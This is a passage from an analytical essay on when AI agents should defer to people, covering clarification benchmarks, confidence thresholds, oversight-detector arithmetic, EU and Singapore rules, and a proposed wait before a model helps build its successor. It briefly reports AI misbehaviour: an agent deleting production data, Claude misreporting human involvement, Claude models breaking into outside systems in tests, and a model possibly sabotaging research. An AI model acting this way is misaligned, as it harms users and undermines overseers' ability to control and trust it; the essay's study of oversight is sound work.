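Claude did the classifying, however, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not check it against the underlying records. Claude might have made the same mistake as the PocketOS agent and rated that deletion as the harmless removal of a test volume. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The data also come from one company's models, and nearly half the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can test and compare results unusually easily.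 Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't settle whether it needs approval. Most emails to customers need none, even though they can't be unsent, while a pricing error that takes a minute to reverse could cost a shop a lot of money before anybody noticed it.

### Experiments with missing information

Records of ordinary use can't show how many questions an agent should have asked but didn't. To count those, researchers remove something from a task and see whether the agent notices.

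Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted 1,131 gaps in 300 database and programming tasks. Some instructions left out a fact, some could mean several things, and some contradicted each other. One instruction was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a stop had to be. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps. The table counts a task as passed if at least one of a model's three attempts succeeded.

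| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
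| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

A task typically had about four gaps, and the agent had to resolve all of them to pass. If the gaps are independent, a model that finds each one 61 percent of the time will find all four about 14 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 seldom detected that anything was missing, whereas Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

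Most gaps became visible only after the work had begun. Claude asked about 61 percent of the gaps in a database task when it had access to the database, but only 11 percent when Trinh and colleagues gave it just the task description. This limits what people can achieve by approving a plan at the start, because neither they nor the agent yet know most of what they will need to decide.

Training can improve a model's judgment about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It got better at asking and passed more tasks, and practice on database tasks also helped it with programming. Newer models also score higher. Scale Labs, which runs the test, now lists scores of 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. In April, no model had passed more than 39 percent of either type of task when it had to ask, or scored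 above 58 on the paper's combined measure of how well it asked.

Current models can question a client well when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each, and instructed agents to clarify important details with a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 percent on a test of what the client wanted. Of the programs written by a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 6 percent worked when it couldn't ask questions, 49 percent when it could, and 75 percent when it had the complete requirements from the start.

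Agents ask far less when they must decide for themselves whether to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12 percent) asked anything in more than 5 percent of cases. Of the 609 questions asked by all the models, 24 percent were about something the user had omitted, and more than half were about something the user had already said.

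Written rules help agents a good deal in telling which decisions need a person. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 scored close to 100 percent when they had a written policy. But incremental delegation is meant for cases that no policy covers, where the agent has to notice for itself that something is missing.

### When the person doesn't know either

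An agent may ask the right person and still get the wrong answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so retrying them would charge those customers twice. The owner hasn't looked at the records and would probably say yes if the agent asked whether to go ahead.

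Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56 percent of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. They then built 64 tasks in which a simulated user did not know all the requirements, but the agent could discover them from the project's files or by running tests. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower on these tasks than when the instructions were complete.

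An agent that investigates before asking can ask a much better question, such as whether the owner still wants to retry payments that customers have already made. It can also ask fewer questions. In the real sessions, the project contained enough information for an agent to work out 52 percent of the useful requirements that users added later.

### Confidence as a signal

An agent could also simply ask whenever it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the case to a person. If the person is always right and delay costs nothing, the cost rule for asking says to hand it over when

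chance of being right < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake).

If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the model should ask whenever it is less than 75 percent sure.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be in each case and estimated the accuracy at which each model switched from mostly asking to mostly acting. It was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, from the same family. Llama 3.3 70B would have asked about most cases even at 100 percent. The models weren't told how serious a mistake would be, so no single switching point was correct. But a company that replaces one model with another could greatly change how often the agent asks without changing its instructions.

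Without the accuracy figures, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. Training on worked examples taught one small model to apply the cost rule almost perfectly, even to a kind of decision that was not in the examples. The training was less successful at teaching it to estimate its accuracy realistically. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and only about 84 percent of its choices were right.

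Leading models also often guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate in November 2026 at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. A model with Astra's rate that knew 65 answers out of 100 would get about 21 of the others wrong and decline to answer only 14. But a low rate doesn't prove good judgment, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question, just as an agent can avoid unapproved mistakes by asking about every step. In September, Artificial Analysis gave its lowest rate, 1 percent, to the very small model MiniCPM5-1B.

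Uncertainty about facts is only a proxy for uncertainty about what people want. A model can have all the facts about a firm's customers without any information on whether the firm would like to email them all. Training data often contains the answer to a factual question, but a preference may exist only in one person's head, or may not form until somebody raises the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. An agent's confidence also doesn't show whether it has the authority to decide.

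An agent is most dangerous when it is confident and wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studied systems in which a weaker model can pass work to a stronger one. As confident mistakes became more common, both accuracy and the rate of requests for help fell. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models that broke into outside systems during security tests had failed to stop because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

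### A million actions and a hundred real questions

A company could instead use a separate detector to pick out the actions that need a person. Even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because so few actions need a person's attention.

Take a million actions, of which 100 need a person, and a detector that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags

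0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094 actions.

Fewer than 1 percent of these questions are about decisions that need a person. Reviewing all the questions at two minutes each takes 336 hours, and the detector still misses five decisions that need a person. The table shows the results for other error rates.

| Real cases caught | False alarm rate | Questions | Share that are real | Hours of review | Decisions missed |
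|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% | 336 | 5 |
| 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 1% | 337 | 1 |
| 83% | 0.4% | 4,083 | 2% | 136 | 17 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,095 | 9% | 36 | 5 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 195 | 49% | 6.5 | 5 |

Cutting false alarms greatly reduces the workload, and catching more of the real cases barely changes it. The third row uses the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode. These are only a rough guide, because auto mode looks for actions that go beyond what the user authorised rather than decisions that need a person.

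Whether 336 hours is too much depends on how long the million actions take. At 1,000 actions an hour, a fleet would take 1,000 hours, and one reviewer on duty at a time would get about ten questions an hour, be busy a third of the time, and answer in three minutes on average. The greater difficulty is judging well when 99 questions in 100 are false alarms. Reviewers who caught 13.6 percent of the real cases put to them, like the testers in Anthropic's August study, would stop only 13 of the 100 real cases. They would stop 72 if they caught 76 percent, as volunteers did with the best prompts, but half the requests those volunteers saw were unsafe, compared with one in 100 here.

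Asking a person about every irreversible action is a much cruder rule, but it might need less review. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, the rule would produce 8,000 questions, about a fifth fewer than the detector. It would catch only those of the 100 real cases that were irreversible.

A second check on the flagged actions can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first detector. If it had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, it would cut the 10,094 questions to about 190, nearly half of them about decisions that do need a person. However, missed decisions would rise from five to about ten.

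Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for other break-ins like those in its security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. People spending two minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 300,000 hours to read them all, so it would be hard to rule out that Claude missed a fifth incident.

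### Decisions made in small steps

A detector that judges one action at a time can miss a decision that is spread across many actions. Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent move up to 2 percent of its orders between suppliers each week without asking. The agent keeps finding slightly better prices at one new supplier, and after 50 weeks that supplier has all the orders. Directors would normally debate whether to depend on a single supplier, but no weekly change was large enough to require the agent to ask them.

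Applying the cost rule to each step would not help. If each move has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $10,000 loss, asking about it saves an expected $20 and costs $35, so under the rule the agent should go ahead each time. But fifty such moves have an expected loss of $1,000, and one question about the whole change would still cost about $35. The danger can also grow faster than the number of steps, because the new supplier's failure would barely affect the manufacturer after the first few moves but would leave it with nothing to sell after the last few.

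Steps that are easy to undo one at a time can also become irreversible together. The directors could reverse any week's move a week later, but by the end of the year the old suppliers may have taken on other customers or closed their production lines. Anthropic's estimate of 0.8 percent leaves out cases like this because it is based on rating each action separately.

Some combinations of steps are forbidden even though each step is allowed. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the agent had permission to read the invoices, write a report and email the auditor, but not to send the auditor the raw invoices. If different agents take the steps, they may all lack the information needed to recognise that the combination is forbidden.

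One remedy is to measure change from the last position a person approved, rather than from the previous step. If the agent had to ask each time it had moved another 10 percent of orders, the directors would get a question every five weeks, and the first would arrive when the new supplier had only 10 percent of the orders. This works only if somebody thinks to measure the right quantity. Regular reviews can catch changes that nobody thought to measure, but the reviewers need to ask whether they would choose the company's present position if they were starting afresh. If they only compare this week with last week, they will see only a small change, as the agent did.

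## Which decisions could still wait for a person

An agent that has misunderstood its situation will often misjudge whether to ask about it, so it is safer for people to settle beforehand which kinds of decision must wait for them. Four tests help to sort these decisions:

1. Is the time to harm longer than the latency?
2. Can people undo the action?
3. Is there a safe holding action?
4. Can one answer cover many cases?

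If a person can answer before waiting does harm, the AI should ask and wait. If the answer would come too late, a holding action may gain enough time. Without one, the AI can still act at once if people would notice a mistake while they can still undo it. Otherwise, people have to set a rule for the case in advance.

An answer that covers many cases also saves review capacity, which a holding action does not.

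### Nine decisions

| Decision | Time before waiting does harm | Can people undo it? | Holding action | One answer for many cases? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a high-speed order | Microseconds | Seldom | Stop trading, which can hurt others | Yes, a size limit | No, because the price changes before anyone can read the order |
| Raising a trading limit | Usually hours | Not the losses it allows | Keep the old limit | Yes, it governs all later orders | Yes, because the firm only misses some trades |
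| Reopening a halted market | Minutes to hours | Seldom | Keep the halt | Partly, since each fall may have a new cause | Briefly, because owners can't sell during the halt |
| Isolating a computer | Seconds to minutes | Usually | Isolation is one | Yes, a list of exempt machines | No, because an intruder can spread first |
| Patching a hospital system | Often days | Not always | Block outside access | Yes, for identical machines | Yes, while staff test the patch, if blocking access is safe |
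| Deleting production data | Usually weeks | Only with a backup or delay | Keep the data | Partly, by type and age | Yes, because keeping data a little longer is cheap |
| Sending a large payment | Usually hours | Often not | Hold the money | Yes, for known payees and amounts | Yes, because staff can check with the payee |
| Releasing software | Usually days | Not if it stops machines from starting | Keep the old version | Partly, through a release plan | Yes, because users still have a working version |
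| Letting a new model help build its successor | Weeks or months | Doubtful | Use the older model | Yes, for all such uses | Yes, because research can continue with the older model |

In several rows, only one of the two choices can be fully undone. A firm can lower a trading limit today and raise it tomorrow, but it can't recover money lost under a limit that was too high. Software can therefore lower limits, isolate machines and halt trading by itself, while people decide when to raise limits, reconnect machines and reopen the market. This division works badly where the cautious choice hurts somebody, as when trading firms all stopped buying in May 2010.

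Decisions of the same kind can also differ in urgency. A high-speed trader's order can't wait, but the fund company whose program sold futures so quickly that day had taken hours to complete a similar sale before. So it could have had someone approve this sale in stages.

People should also check who is claiming that a decision is urgent. Fraudsters often insist that a payment must go out within the hour, because a phone call to the real supplier would expose them. An agent that took its deadline from the request would let the fraudster decide how long it could wait for a person.

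Seven of the nine decisions can wait at least a few minutes, but the share of actions that can wait may be much smaller, because a trading firm places a huge number of orders for every limit it raises.

### The load from irreversible actions

Suppose a company makes its agents ask a person before every irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agent actions are irreversible. At that rate, a million actions would produce 8,000 questions, which would take about 267 hours to answer at two minutes each.

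The earlier fleet's eight such questions an hour would keep one reviewer busy 27 percent of the time. A fleet ten times as fast would need at least three reviewers on duty.

Many of the questions will be alike, so the company could group them by type. Suppose 95 percent of the irreversible actions fall into 200 types, such as sending a standard renewal notice to an existing customer, and a person spends 15 minutes deciding the rule for each type. That takes 50 hours, and the 400 actions that fit no type take another 13. Checking one in 20 of the actions the rules allow adds about 13 hours.

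The company could instead have its agents ask for approval at the planning stage. If the 8,000 actions belong to 500 projects and a person spends six minutes on each plan, reviewing the plans takes 50 hours. But agents often discover what they need to do only after starting, so suppose half the irreversible actions are missing from the plans and need separate approval.

| When the agents ask | Questions | Hours |
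|---|---|---|
| Before every irreversible action | 8,000 | 267 |
| Once for each type, and for actions that fit no type | 600 | 63 |
| The same, with a check of one in 20 of the rest | 980 | 76 |
| Once for each plan, and for actions missing from the plans | 4,500 | 183 |

All of these inputs except the 0.8 percent are illustrative. Grouping saves time whenever a rule that takes 15 minutes replaces more than seven two-minute questions. But each rule here covers 38 actions on average, so some of the time saved should go into writing the rules carefully.

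*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software that could do this grouping. Designers list the actions that need a person's approval, and a program outside the agents pauses any action on the list. The program can check whether an earlier approval covers the action before interrupting anyone.

They tested a prototype on three demonstration tasks.

| Task | Uses of a tool per run | Reviews per run |
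|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Emergency response | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| Supply chain | 32.2 | 9.3 |

At these rates, a million uses of a tool would produce 77,000 to 289,000 questions, roughly 10 to 36 times as many as if the system asked only about irreversible actions. Luo and Leon-Garcia built these tasks to show that the mechanism works, so everyday systems might need fewer reviews. A script approved every request, so the runs provide no evidence about how quickly or how well people would answer.

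### What the EU and the Singapore Consensus ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Under the provision's original wording, which activemind.legal reproduces, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse the output, and stop the system in a safe state.

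These requirements fit the tests for undoing an action and for a holding action. They mostly put a person on the loop, able to step in, rather than requiring approval beforehand. The exception is for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. *Article 14* prohibits acting on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistake could do serious harm.

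None of this applies yet. An amendment now in force moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education or the courts, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Businesses had worried that there were too few technical standards to follow.

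Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. An agent counts as high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product or meant for one of eight listed areas. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, acting by itself isn't enough. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on developers' duty to make overseers aware of the bias and not adequately addressing how design and working conditions cause it. The experiments on human attention and approval support this criticism, since better prompts helped people but urging them to pay attention did not.

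The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities and advice with no legal force, deals with agents more directly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July after a meeting in Singapore. According to Principle 10 of its companion report on agents, people can't approve every action in a long chain, so they should make decisions at points chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They can approve an action beforehand, watch the agent work, review actions in batches or use AI to help them.

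Bengio and colleagues also cite four triggers for human approval from Singapore's framework for agents: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. The trigger for unusual behaviour could catch an action that no rule anticipated, if something other than the agent monitors the agent's behaviour.

Principle 10 also lets a company relax its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works better for moderate stakes than for very high ones. If an agent has taken 8,000 irreversible actions without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 8,000. If an error loses $10,000, the expected loss at that rate is $3.75 per action, far below the $35 cost of asking in the earlier example. If an error loses $10 million, the expected loss could be as high as $3,750 per action, so the company should keep asking. A clean record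 is also weak evidence unless somebody checked the actions well enough to find mistakes.

Neither Article 14 nor Principle 10 specifies how quickly a person must be able to answer, so a company could give its staff a working stop button and still lose a database in nine seconds.

### A wait between one model and the next

The decision to let a new model help build its successor may be the most consequential in the table. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation on the most advanced AI include a compulsory waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could make the period much longer.

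The proposal fits the four tests. The company can continue its research with the older model while it waits, and a single answer covers every such use of the new model. The decision could be hard to undo, because once a model has helped design, train and test its successor, nobody may be able to find all its contributions and remove the harmful ones.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effect of the wait. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. In the median result, full automation of AI research is delayed by about two months. AI able to do nearly all white-collar work is delayed by three and a half to five months.

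Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In their estimate, the delay is short because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These estimates rest on the same model of progress, so they don't confirm each other.

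The wait also has to be longer than people's latency, which here is the time they need to find out whether the new model is safe to use. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely, and thinks pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and wants to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right, a 90-day wait would end long before anyone knew whether the model was safe. It might still be long enough to answer a narrower question, such as whether the new model sabotages the research it is asked to do.

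As Amodei words the proposal, a company could begin using the model when the waiting period ends unless the agency had extended it. He separately wants the government to be able to block dangerous uses inside a company, but if reviewers ran out of time, someone would still have to act to stop the model. A rule that required the reviewers' approval would keep the model on hold until they gave it.

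Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that the company might lengthen the wait. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

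Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said this had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. In Lifland's model, the same delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. These findings are compatible because people can do useful work during a delay even if it barely postpones more powerful AI.

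### Urgent, irreversible and new at once

Some decisions fail all four tests. Suppose an AI defending a hospital's network sees an intruder using a method it doesn't recognise to get closer to the pumps that give patients their drugs. Disconnecting the pumps may interrupt treatment, but waiting may give the intruder time to change the doses. Either mistake could kill someone, and no rule covers the situation.

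An optimist would reply that good preparation removes most such cases. Engineers can build pumps that keep delivering the dose a nurse last set if they lose their connection, so disconnecting them is safe while the AI waits for a person. The hospital can also rank in advance what the AI should protect. This would help against attacks that nobody foresaw, because the ranking is based on what could happen to patients rather than how the intruder got in.

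The pessimist answers that such cases can be rare for each company and still common worldwide. A fleet that takes 1,000 actions an hour takes about 8.8 million a year. If one action in ten million leads to such a case, one will arise about every 14 months in a single fleet, but 24 will arise every day across 10,000 fleets. Attackers also have a reason to create these situations, because a defender who has to guess is easier to beat.

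Nobody can decide in time once such an attack has begun, but people had time earlier to decide whether to connect the pumps to a network and whether to give an AI control over the connection. If the hospital can't find a safe holding action, that is a strong reason to say no to both.

### Slow decisions that fast ones have already settled

Other decisions could wait for months, but thousands of smaller ones settle them first. In the OpenAI project that Lopopolo described, agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months, or roughly 46,000 a week. Suppose a company with such a project wants to keep the option of dropping the agents, and would accept a four-week delay while seven engineers read the code. At 500 lines an hour each, they could read 560,000 lines in that time. The agents would have written that much after about 12 weeks, so directors who met once a quarter could lose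 the option before they first discussed it.

AI research can drift in the same way. Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, observes that AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs like writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. There are many small steps between the two, and none of them has to look like the decision to hand over the research. A waiting period gives people a set time to consider that decision, but the older models can take on more of the work in the meantime.

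Optimists can answer that people keep control if they review the direction early enough. The time between reviews, plus the time people need to decide, must be shorter than the time until going back becomes too difficult. If the directors in the coding example need two weeks to decide, they should hold their first review within ten weeks. Software can also make going back easier. Bengio and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them all at once.

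A pessimist would doubt that the directors will ever choose to go back. At each review, more of the business depends on the agents, and competitors may rely on them even more. Bundling helps with a company's own files but can't reverse what customers, suppliers and former employees have done in the meantime. The directors could still refuse to continue, but refusing would do the company more harm at each review.

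That objection is strongest when directors learn how hard it is to maintain the program without agents only after it has become too hard. They could find out earlier by having the engineers maintain part of the program without agents for a week each quarter. If the work took much longer each time, the directors could limit how much new code the agents wrote until the engineers had caught up.
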